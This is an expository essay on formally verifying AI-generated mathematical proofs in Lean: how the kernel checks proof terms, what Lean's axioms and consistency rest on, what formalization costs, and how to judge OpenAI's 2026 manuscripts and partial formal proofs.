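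### Proofs that nobody understands

If a program checks a proof and nobody reads it, mathematicians may learn that the theorem is true without learning why or picking up methods they can use elsewhere.

This concern is older than modern AI. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another, simplifying it and using it in other work. They argued that formal proofs of a program's correctness could never earn the same trust, because such proofs are so long and tedious that nobody would read, explain, simplify or reuse them.

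In the same year, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether the Four Colour Theorem had a proof. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to check a huge number of cases. Tanswell and Berg quote Tymoczko's complaint that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the theorem. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person could take in and verify the whole argument. If a computer filled in part of it, he said, mathematicians were relying on something like an experiment.

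NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript two weeks after the announcement. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the ideas fit together, though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

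Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called OpenAI's manuscript "a terribly written paper". He is not a neutral judge, because he had been working on the same problem and was in a dispute with OpenAI over how it found its result. But he made a similar criticism of the preliminary results he had rushed out himself. Few mathematicians thought OpenAI's result was wrong, because it came with a formal proof that Lean accepted. A preprint has since argued, however, that the formal proof does not follow the manuscript's argument.

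In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Tao went further, arguing that blindly pursuing solutions is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding area but are not destinations. The Indian Express reports that he thinks failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and that AI systems may reach solutions so quickly that nobody explores the alternatives. At a Stanford symposium earlier that year, he suggested judging a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

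In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that a formally correct proof can still contribute nothing, for example because its theorem is trivial or unrelated to anything mathematicians care about. They add that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable for their ideas. They cite the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods by searching for proofs.

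### Whether a theorem is true and why

These are good reasons to want more than a formal proof, but not to doubt a theorem that has one. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) treats the correctness of AI proofs as the first question and their wider significance as another. Tao also includes verification among the goals of solving problems, but he objects to stopping before the community has understood the result, accepted it and worked it into the standard theory.

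Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even if nobody understands the proof. For example, mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis. A correct proof of it, even an unreadable one, would make those results unconditional, and people looking for a counterexample could stop.

The history of computer-assisted proofs also counts against requiring a proof to be surveyable. Most mathematicians now accept the Four Colour Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages across many papers, more than any one person could take in. The people who worked on the classification expect the proof to contain errors but believe experts could fix them. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on someone having calculated correctly, and people make mistakes in routine calculations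 more often than computers do.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read long formal proofs for pleasure, but people do read, discuss and reuse the programs that check them, and every new proof is another chance to notice a fault in those programs. Hales and colleagues consider a formal proof in HOL Light, the system they mainly used, more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has only been through peer review. They did not measure this, and they were judging a system they had chosen, but their experience with the *Annals* supports their view.

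People can also come to understand a proof after it has been checked. Fermat's Last Theorem already has a proof that experts can explain, and Claude's formal proof follows a simplified version of it. For a new result, someone can study the checked proof later and rewrite it without having to watch for errors. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Eric Vergo pointed out that AI systems can save a record of every failed attempt and change of strategy, while human mathematicians forget theirs. Tao replied that in his own work with an AI system, such records had sometimes been more interesting than the final results. These records may help, but someone still has to explain the proofs, and Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than readable accounts of them.

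Understanding a proof also provides some evidence that it is correct. Emily Riehl, a mathematician who has argued for stricter standards for AI-written proofs, noted in the same thread that human proofs are more reliable than their text alone would suggest. The mathematicians who wrote them can often supply a missing argument, and even when a written proof has a mistake, the theorem is often true. If nobody understands a formal proof and the checker turns out to be faulty, there is little other evidence for the theorem.

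Tanswell and Berg argue that formal checking cannot make up for an AI system's unreliability, because an AI system also translates the informal proof into Lean. If Lean rejects the translation, the original proof may still be right. If Lean accepts it, the system may have changed the theorem or added an assumption. A person then has to search the formal text for these changes, which may be no easier than checking the original proof. They also hold that trusting a program, however reliable, provides a different kind of justification from following a proof.

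Lean's acceptance of a translation does not establish that the original paper is correct. But someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not need the formal proof to match a paper. They need to read only the formal statement, its definitions and any added axioms. Hales's team kept this part as short as it could. It stated the Kepler conjecture in a few lines, as a limit on how many balls fit inside a large sphere, which let it avoid the general theory of volume.

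## How Lean checks a proof

Lean's kernel checks a proof of 17 million lines the same way it checks a proof of four lines. It processes the definitions and theorems one at a time. For each theorem, it determines what the proof establishes and compares that with the theorem's statement. The theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n is small enough to follow by hand.

### From source text to a proof term

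This looks too obvious to need a proof, but it does not follow immediately from Lean's definition of addition. Lean builds the natural numbers from `zero` and an operation `succ`, short for successor, which adds one. The number 2 is `succ (succ zero)`. Two rules define addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + succ k = succ (a + k)

Both rules work on the second number, so n + 0 = n is the first rule. Neither rule applies to 0 + n while n is unknown, so the proof that 0 + n = n uses induction. It shows that the equation holds for 0, and that if it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1.

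```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and statement. The third line covers the case of 0, where `rfl` (for reflexivity) proves the equation if the two sides are the same once computed. The fourth line uses the induction hypothesis `ih`, which is 0 + k = k, and `congrArg Nat.succ` adds one to both sides.

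Lean first turns the statement into a type. In most programming languages, types classify data. For example, 5 has type `Nat`, and a compiler rejects a program that supplies text where a `Nat` belongs. In Lean, a proposition is also a type, and its members are its proofs. As Freer and Subramanian put it, to prove a proposition P, one constructs a term of type P. A term is any expression in Lean's language, so checking a proof is the same kind of task as checking that a program uses numbers and text in the right places.

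| Proposition | What a proof of it consists of |
|---|---|
| P and Q | A proof of P paired with a proof of Q |
| P implies Q | A function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| For every n, P(n) | A function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n) |
| There is an n such that P(n) | A number n paired with a proof of P(n) |
| False | Nothing, because this type has no members |

Cole's certificate in Lean proved a "there is" statement by giving two numbers and a proof that they have the right product. The theorem `zero_plus` is a "for every" statement, so its proof has to be a function.

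The tactics `induction`, `rfl` and `exact` run programs that build this function. Tidied up for reading, the result is:

```
fun (n : Nat) =>
  Nat.rec (motive := fun m => 0 + m = m)
    (Eq.refl 0)
    (fun (k : Nat) (ih : 0 + k = k) => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
    n
```

`Nat.rec` is the principle of induction for natural numbers. It takes the property to prove (the "motive"), a proof for 0, a function that turns a proof for any number into a proof for the next, and the number n. `Eq.refl 0` is a proof that 0 = 0. The kernel checks the whole proof term, not the tactics that produced it.

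### What the kernel compares

The kernel first confirms that the statement is a meaningful proposition. It then computes the type of each part of the term and compares it with the type that the surrounding expression requires.

| Part of the term | Type it has | Type it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `Eq.refl 0` | 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| `congrArg Nat.succ ih` | succ (0 + k) = succ k | 0 + succ k = succ k |
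| The whole function | For every n, 0 + n = n | For every n, 0 + n = n |

The types in the first row differ as written, but they agree once the first rule for addition turns 0 + 0 into 0. In the second row, the other rule turns 0 + succ k into succ (0 + k). The last row matches exactly, so the kernel accepts the theorem and adds its name and statement to the environment, the record of everything accepted so far.

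These comparisons follow a small set of rules. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes a second checker for Lean, written in Lean, and sets out the rules for a simplified language with only six kinds of expression: variables, names of earlier definitions and theorems, functions, applications of a function to an argument, function types, and universes, which are the types of types.

Many steps in a proof use the rule for applying a function. If f takes a member of type A and returns a member of type B, and a has type A, then f(a) has type B. When A and B are propositions, this is the step from "A implies B" and "A" to "B". B can depend on the argument, so applying `zero_plus` to 7 gives a proof that 0 + 7 = 7. Another rule is used to build functions. If an expression has type B whenever x has type A, then the function that takes x to that expression is a proof that A implies B.

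Lean sorts types into an endless series of universes to prevent a paradox. `Nat` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on. If `Type` had itself as its type, authors could prove any statement, even a false one, with a relative of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

Finally, a conversion rule lets a term of one type be used as a term of another if the two types are equal by computation. The kernel computes by replacing names with their definitions, substituting arguments into functions, and applying recursion rules such as the two for addition. Two proofs of the same proposition also count as equal. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) gives the example of the number 5 packaged with a proof that it is less than 10. Two such packages are equal even if their proofs differ.

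Applying the addition rules one step at a time would take far too long for large numbers. Cole's number needs more than 10²⁰ symbols when written with `succ`. The kernel therefore has built-in versions of 15 functions on natural numbers, including multiplication. These work on ordinary numerals, so the kernel can check Cole's factorization in almost no time.

### Breaking the proof

Suppose the author replaces the last line of the proof with `| succ k ih => rfl`, which works only if 0 + succ k and succ k are equal by computation. The kernel turns 0 + succ k into succ (0 + k), removes `succ` from both sides, and compares 0 + k with k. Neither addition rule applies, because k is unknown, so the kernel rejects the proof. The theorem is true, but this proof doesn't use the induction hypothesis, 0 + k = k, which is the missing step.

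The proof of a false theorem can fail in a less obvious place. If we change the statement to 0 + n = n + 1 and keep the original proof, the step from k to k + 1 still works, because adding one to both sides of 0 + k = k + 1 gives the next case. The proof fails only at 0, where it needs 0 + 0 = 0 + 1. This computes to 0 = 1, but `Eq.refl 0` proves only that 0 = 0. A referee who concentrated on the induction step would have approved the proof.

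Normally, the part of Lean that runs the tactics reports both errors before anything reaches the kernel. If a fault in that part caused it to accept a bad proof, the kernel would still make the comparison and reject the term.

### Admitting new types and axioms

The kernel checks definitions as well as theorems. For an ordinary definition, it confirms that the expression has its declared type, and can then replace the name with the expression in later computations. Inductive types, which introduce new kinds of objects, require more checks.

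An author defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, the ways to build its members. `Nat` has two, `zero` and `succ`. The kernel uses this list to generate the type's recursor, such as `Nat.rec`, and the recursor's computation rules. Because the kernel generates the induction principle, an author cannot supply a wrong one. Carneiro contrasts this with Rocq, where authors write recursive functions directly and the kernel must separately check that the recursion is legitimate. That check has caused soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Lean avoids this check, but generating the recursor correctly is also complicated.

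The kernel also has to refuse some lists of constructors, such as this one:

```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

The constructor `mk` makes a member of `Bad` out of any proof that `Bad` has no members, which in Lean is a function from `Bad` to `False`. If Lean allowed this, any member b would have to come from such a function f, and applying f to b would prove `False`. So `Bad` would have no members. But `mk` would turn the proof of that into a member of `Bad`, which is a contradiction. The kernel prevents this by rejecting any definition in which a constructor takes a function whose input is the type being defined.

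An axiom has no proof, so the kernel checks only that its statement is meaningful and then accepts it. An author could declare 0 = 1 as an axiom and prove anything from it. Lean's `sorry` works similarly, using a special axiom that supplies a proof of any proposition. Lean's three standard axioms make much more limited claims.

- `propext`, or propositional extensionality, asserts that if P implies Q and Q implies P, then P = Q. A proof can then replace "n is even" with "n is not odd" wherever it appears.
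- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, types that an author makes by treating related objects as the same. It asserts that if a and b are related, they become equal in the quotient. Freer and Subramanian give the integers as an example: a pair of natural numbers (a, b) represents a − b, and (a, b) is related to (c, d) when a + d = b + c. The axiom makes (2, 5) and (0, 3) the same integer, −3.
- `Classical.choice` asserts that, given a proof that a type has at least one member, one can take a member of it. Nothing in the axiom says which member, so a proof can establish that an object exists without any way to compute it.

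Lean derives the law that every proposition is either true or false from these axioms, and most of Mathlib relies on it. The proof of `zero_plus` uses none of them.

### Why the author of the proof does not matter

A tactic can run for hours, use unverified methods, or contain serious mistakes, but it can affect the result of the check only through the term it builds. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Lean's developers can therefore add elaborate automation that users don't have to trust. In slides from 2026, they describe a tactic called `grind` that combines several methods for equations, inequalities and case analysis, and still produces ordinary proof terms for the kernel.

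The same applies to a generator that is trying to deceive. Lean rejects a fake citation because a term can cite only what is already in the environment. Trying a billion terms doesn't help either, because a false statement has no proof if the rules are correct. The generator can still choose a misleading statement or add an axiom, but readers can inspect both.

This guarantee requires the kernel to run in isolation from the generator's code. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. They normally run in the same process as the kernel, and Carneiro notes that they can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. A safe check passes the finished terms as data to a fresh copy of the kernel and runs none of the generator's code there. Broekhoff points out that this separation is practical because the kernel's interface is simple. It takes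 an environment and a declaration, and returns either a larger environment or an error.

Logicians call the underlying principle the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. In the late 1960s, he began work on Automath, one of the first proof-checking systems. A proof assistant satisfies the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can then inspect that program or write their own checking program.

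Isabelle and HOL Light follow a different design, called LCF after a system that Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s. In an LCF system, a theorem is a value of a protected data type, usually named `thm`. Only a few functions in the kernel can create such values, and each applies one rule of logic. For example, one function might take the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and return the theorem "Q". A tactic can be arbitrarily complicated, but the programming language's type system ensures that it can produce a theorem only by calling these functions.

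To prove 0 + n = n in HOL Light, a program proves the case of 0, then the step from k to k + 1, and combines them with a theorem stating the principle of induction. The kernel checks each inference as it happens, so the system doesn't need to keep a proof term. This saves a lot of memory in a project as large as Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. But once the program finishes, there is normally no complete proof to give to another checker. To repeat the check, someone has to rerun the author's scripts and trust the programming language to protect `thm` while they run.

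The difference between LCF systems and Lean is smaller in practice than it sounds. LCF systems can record their inferences and export them to a separate checker, and a Lean user who only compiles a file trusts a kernel that runs in the same process as the tactics. But Lean's design has a clear advantage for a proof written by an unknown generator, because a checker on another computer can verify the finished proof term without the program that made it.

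### Checking millions of lines

The kernel checks each theorem once. Later proofs can then use the theorem by name, and the kernel only needs to check that its statement fits where it is used. The kernel rarely needs to examine the earlier proof again, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

Citing earlier theorems instead of repeating their proofs greatly reduces the checking in a long development. Suppose that in a chain of 31 theorems, each theorem after the first cites the previous one twice. The kernel checks 31 short proofs, but if the last proof were written out without citations, it would contain 2³⁰ copies of the first, or about a billion. Bolan and colleagues saved work in the same way with their algebraic laws. About 8.2 million of the implications were true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and the rest followed from those by general facts about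 implication.

The total work therefore grows roughly with the combined size of the proof terms. Carneiro timed two checkers on Mathlib and its dependencies, using a single thread of a laptop processor. The standard kernel took about 45 minutes, and his own checker took 59 minutes.

Several machines can also split the work. Suppose one file proves theorem A and another uses it to prove theorem B. One machine can check the proof of A while a second checks the proof of B, taking A's statement as given. If both succeed, B has a complete proof. The machines have to use exactly the same statement of A, and someone has to make sure the proof of A doesn't depend on B, which would make the argument circular.

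Running the tactics can take much longer than checking the terms they build. In one test by the Lean developers, the running time of Lean's default tactics grew faster than the length of the program the proof was about. Someone who receives the finished proof terms can check them without rerunning the tactics.

A short proof can still be slow to check if it relies on computation. For example, a one-line proof could require the kernel to confirm that 2^61 − 1 is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root, about 1.5 billion numbers. On a smaller scale, authors sometimes prove once that a program gives correct answers, then have the kernel run it as part of a proof. Carneiro notes that such proofs are comparatively rare, partly because the kernel is not very efficient at running them.

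Lean also has a feature that compiles a computation and runs it outside the kernel's rules, which can be much faster. But the compiled program may call code in other languages that is unrelated to the definitions in the proof. Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it.

Comparing two types can even go on forever. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found an expression in this kind of theory whose computation never ends, and Carneiro shows how to write it in Lean. More generally, Broekhoff explains that no program can decide in every case whether two expressions are equal under Lean's rules. The kernel's methods work well on proofs people actually write, and many parts of the kernel limit how long or how deeply they compute. If the kernel reaches a limit, it rejects the proof.

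As a result, the kernel sometimes rejects a proof that the rules allow. It may accept that x equals y and that y equals z, but fail to confirm that x equals z. The author can usually fix this by adding y as an explicit intermediate step. Such an error makes extra work for the author, but it does not make a false theorem appear proved.

### Whether the rules themselves are consistent

If Lean's rules allowed a proof of `False`, every statement would be provable, and even a kernel that applied them perfectly would be useless. In his 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Carneiro argued that the rules are consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Lean needs them because each of its universes acts like a small, self-contained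 world of sets. Set theorists regard these cardinals as a fairly weak addition to ZFC, and Avigad and colleagues describe Lean as only slightly stronger than ordinary set theory.

The argument interprets every type as a set and every term as a member of the corresponding set. In Broekhoff's description, a true proposition becomes a set with one member and a false one becomes the empty set, so all proofs of a true proposition become the same object. Carneiro's main theorem is that if a term has a certain type under Lean's rules, the object it represents belongs to the set that represents the type. A proof of `False` would therefore have to represent a member of the empty set, which has no members.

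The thesis contains an error, though it does not seem to undermine this conclusion. Carneiro also claimed to prove unique typing, the property that if a term has two types, those types are equal under the rules. His proof ranked typing facts by how many times they used the conversion rule. It required that substituting a term of rank j into one of rank i would give rank max(i, j), but the result can have rank i + j, so the induction fails. Carneiro now lists unique typing as a conjecture, though he still believes it. He says that the consistency result still holds because there are other ways to reach the set interpretation that don't rely on unique typing. Broekhoff reports, however, that using one of them would change the proof significantly.

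Lean now also has features that the 2019 argument did not cover, including more complicated inductive types and an extra rule for when two structures are equal. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich deals with some of them. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a POPL talk abstract, nobody had yet formalized the soundness proof. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) adds that researchers have partly formalized a proof of the typing properties for a fragment of the theory and are working on the rest. A contradiction in the rules still seems unlikely. Rocq uses a closely related theory studied for decades, and Broekhoff attributes the proofs of `False` regularly reported in Rocq to faults in the program.

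Lean cannot prove its own consistency, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can do so. A stronger theory can prove that Lean is consistent, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. A reader who accepts Lean's theorems therefore has to accept some assumptions without proof, as with any other foundation for mathematics.

For some theorems, trusting a Lean proof requires only that Lean's rules are consistent. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, Lean could confirm a counterexample by arithmetic, which would prove the theorem's negation. So if Lean's rules are consistent and allow a proof of the theorem, the theorem is true. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the same point about all theorems stating that a mechanical search would never find a counterexample. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent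 to a statement of this form. The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes differing by 2 is not known to be, because no single calculation could refute it. Trusting a proof of that claim requires the stronger assumption that Lean's rules prove only true statements about numbers.

The kernel also has to follow the rules correctly. Carneiro is trying to prove this for his own checker, which closely mirrors the standard kernel, so many faults in one are likely to appear in the other. He has verified the main functions that compute types and compare expressions, and has already found a soundness bug in the process. The verification still needs some form of the unique typing conjecture, and it does not yet cover inductive types or the code that adds new declarations to the environment. Carneiro considers the omission of that code the most significant gap, since nobody can use the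 kernel without it.

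## Deciding when to ask for a formal proof

Someone has to write a formal proof before the kernel can check it, so asking for one makes sense only if the errors it is likely to prevent would do enough harm to justify that work.

Suppose a research group wants to build on a new 20-page paper. The group thinks there is a 5% chance that the main theorem is false, in which case the group would waste 2,000 hours before finding out. The expected loss is 100 hours. If formalizing the paper takes 40 hours a page, or 800 hours, the group should build on the paper without a formal proof. If an AI system can write the formal proof and the group needs only ten hours to read the formal statement and run the checks, it should ask for one. The group would still need those ten hours no matter how easy it becomes to write the proof.

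Who formalizes the proof also matters. An author who used an AI system to find a proof can usually have it formalized more easily than a referee can, and has more to gain from doing so.

### What formalization costs

Formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a working week, or 40 hours, according to a 2005 estimate by the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, quoted by Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Research mathematics is harder to formalize. Flyspeck took 20 person-years, or about 40,000 hours, which is 160 hours for each of the 250 pages of conventional argument in Hales's proof, although the team also had to formalize the computer calculations.

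Formalizing a proof was still slow work for people in the 2020s. In 2023 Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, and Maryna Viazovska began planning to formalize her proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, which had won her a Fields Medal. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that Hariharan's team had worked on the formalization over two years when the AI system Gauss produced a complete formal proof. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case from the paper alone, in about 120,000 lines.

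The best-known figures from 2026 are in hours and days, but they measure different things from the older ones.

| Formalization | Reported figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| One textbook page (2005) | 40 hours | One person's labour, as a rough estimate |
| Kepler conjecture (2003–2014) | 20 person-years | The whole team's labour, on both the text and the calculations |
| Sphere packing in eight dimensions | Two years | Calendar time before an AI system finished the proof |
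| Navier–Stokes (2026) | 17 hours | Elapsed time for OpenAI's system to formalize and verify its proof |
| Vinogradov's three-primes theorem (2026) | 3 days | Elapsed time for AI agents running on three consumer subscriptions |

OpenAI's figure of 17 hours doesn't include the 88 hours its model took to find the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Cook compares the 17 hours with the time people would have needed. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, which gives 132,800 person-hours for the 166-page manuscript, and concludes that the time needed has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

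This comparison is between human labour and elapsed time. If all of OpenAI's roughly ten thousand agents had worked on the formalization for the full 17 hours, they would have spent about 170,000 agent-hours, more than Cook's figure for people. His factor of 20 is also a guess. At Flyspeck's rate of 160 hours a page, people would need about 26,600 hours. The agents did cut the waiting time greatly, but the 17-hour figure is a poor guide to what OpenAI paid.

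The Vinogradov experiment is better evidence that formalization has become cheap. The Fermat run used about six billion tokens of output from an internal model, so most readers could not repeat it. Vinogradov's theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic reports that its researchers formalized it on the same collaborative platform, using three personal Claude Max plans, which anyone can buy. But this is a single success, reported by the company that sells the subscriptions, and we can't tell from it how often such attempts fail.

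The effort a formal proof takes also varies between subjects. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc., the company behind Gauss, told Scientific American that many areas still lack the building blocks in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow suspects that the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, is very large in theoretical computer science. A commenter on his post puts it at around 1,000 for three recent AI-assisted formalizations about Turing machines with several tapes. If Mathlib already has the definitions a theorem needs, asking for a formal proof is usually a modest request. Otherwise, the author has to write them, and the reader has more definitions to check.

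### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release of math manuscripts contains 372 families of related results, which came from giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the results come with formal proofs, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports the company's warning that some of the others could contain problems.

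OpenAI had set a higher standard in an earlier release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. But OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first.

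OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by the sign error within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. They also noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems.

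The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, points out that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. This is weak evidence that formalization works, because the three withdrawals trace back to one error and about 58% of the main results had no Lean proof. An error unrelated to formalization would have had a better than even chance of occurring in that group.

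thezvi also argues that the results must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. That argument was premature in October. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty, found seven of them relevant, and saw that only one had a Lean proof. He expected acceptance to take time.

The argument was somewhat stronger by late November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported only three withdrawals. But it cited a report that errors had invalidated the conclusions of some of the corrected papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

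For someone who wants to use one of these results, the 42% matters less than whether that theorem has a formal proof. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so a Lean file for the main result may not cover the corollary the reader needs. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A formal proof of a special case does not establish the rest of the problem.

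A reader who can't get everything formalized should start with the results that other results depend on. Trying to formalize the faulty argument would have exposed the error before it spread to two more papers.

### What a partial formal proof is worth

Authors sometimes formalize only some of the lemmas in a proof. If 95 out of 100 lemmas have formal proofs but the other five contain the main difficulty, the reader has learned little about whether the theorem is true. This is a realistic worry, since the First Proof referees found AI systems careful with routine steps and vague about the hardest ones. Checking each lemma separately would also miss any mistake in how the lemmas fit together.

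A more useful arrangement is to formalize the derivation of the main theorem first, with the unproved lemmas stated precisely. Lean then confirms that the theorem follows from those lemmas, and experts can concentrate on them. The theorem remains conditional until someone proves them. Fortnow describes how Tristan Buckmaster published three results on fluid equations that had Lean-verified proofs, but cautiously held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it.

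An author may also assume a published theorem instead of formalizing its proof. This is often sensible, because the theorem may be well established and take months to formalize. The assumption can appear in the formal statement as a hypothesis, and the reader then has to judge whether it is true exactly as written. Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem surprising (h : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
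  absurd (h 10) (Nat.lt_irrefl 10)
```

The hypothesis `h` is the assumption that every natural number is less than 10. Applying it to 10 gives 10 < 10, a contradiction, from which anything follows. The proof is valid, but it establishes only that 2 + 2 = 5 if every natural number is less than 10. The proof doesn't use `sorry`, and a list of the axioms it depends on would not include `h`, because `h` is part of the statement.

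False hypotheses in research papers are much harder to spot. One of the failed First Proof solutions applied a published result everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. If an author wrote the stronger version as a hypothesis, Lean could accept every later step. The reader should therefore compare each assumed result and its conditions with the source. Buzzard, quoted by Anthropic, says the Fermat formalization has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics", so its readers have no assumed results to compare.

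In other cases, the certificate covers only a computation. Suppose a paper argues that a conjecture is true if 10,000 particular graphs have a certain property, and a verified program confirms that they all do. The reader still has to check that those graphs cover every case. If the paper missed one, the conjecture could be false even though the computation was correct. A formal proof should also cover the paper's argument, as Flyspeck's did.

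A computation may be enough to verify a counterexample, such as a solution to an equation that supposedly has none. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 main results. Some counterexamples are infinite or complicated objects that require a long proof, but looking for a simpler certificate is worthwhile before asking for a formal proof.

Even a complete formal proof may not certify the paper that comes with it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof, though Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The differences matter to anyone reusing a lemma from the paper, because the Lean proof may not include it.

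### Programs with a written specification

The same method works for software that has a specification, which is a precise written description of what the program should do. A formal proof shows that the program meets its specification. Cook suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out a financial agreement) never creates a liability above a fixed limit. He considers such problems easier than formalizing research mathematics and thinks the return on the effort is easier to calculate.

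A typical specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A proof of this covers every file that the program compresses, which testing could not do. But it doesn't cover how the program handles a damaged file, or one that an attacker has written by hand.

lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, had bugs of this sort in 2026. A programmer fed it large numbers of unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and found no errors in the code that the proofs covered. There were two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive parser, which reads the structure of a compressed file and which nobody had verified. A malicious file could make the parser run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use, and it allowed access to memory outside the permitted area. Neither bug was in the kernel,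 and neither contradicted a theorem that Lean had accepted.

The proofs had never covered the faulty parts of lean-zip, so some programmers objected that it was misleading to call these bugs in verified software. But an attacker can exploit any part of a program. Anyone relying on verified software should first ask which parts the proof covers, which inputs it allows, and what it assumes about the compiler and runtime. Developers can extend the proof to more of these. For example, the proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, reach down to the compiled binary. Tests usually have far larger gaps than proofs, so the lean-zip bugs are a reason to test verified software as well, rather than to stop verifying it.

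### Claims about the world and about intentions

Lean can prove that a conclusion follows from a mathematical description of something physical, but not that the description is accurate. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for instance, concerns equations that treat a fluid as continuous. Real water is made of molecules, so a proof that a solution of the equations becomes infinite does not mean that water can move infinitely fast. We need observations to find out how far the equations apply to real fluids.

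In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that many physicists consider this question of little relevance because the theory's predictions already match measurements.

OpenAI described related material as proving the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of elementary particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit replies that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model, because it lacks a Higgs field and the symmetry breaking the model requires. Woit is a fierce critic of the release and had taken only a quick look at the text. Even a flawless formal proof could not settle the dispute, because he and OpenAI disagree about what the mathematics describes.

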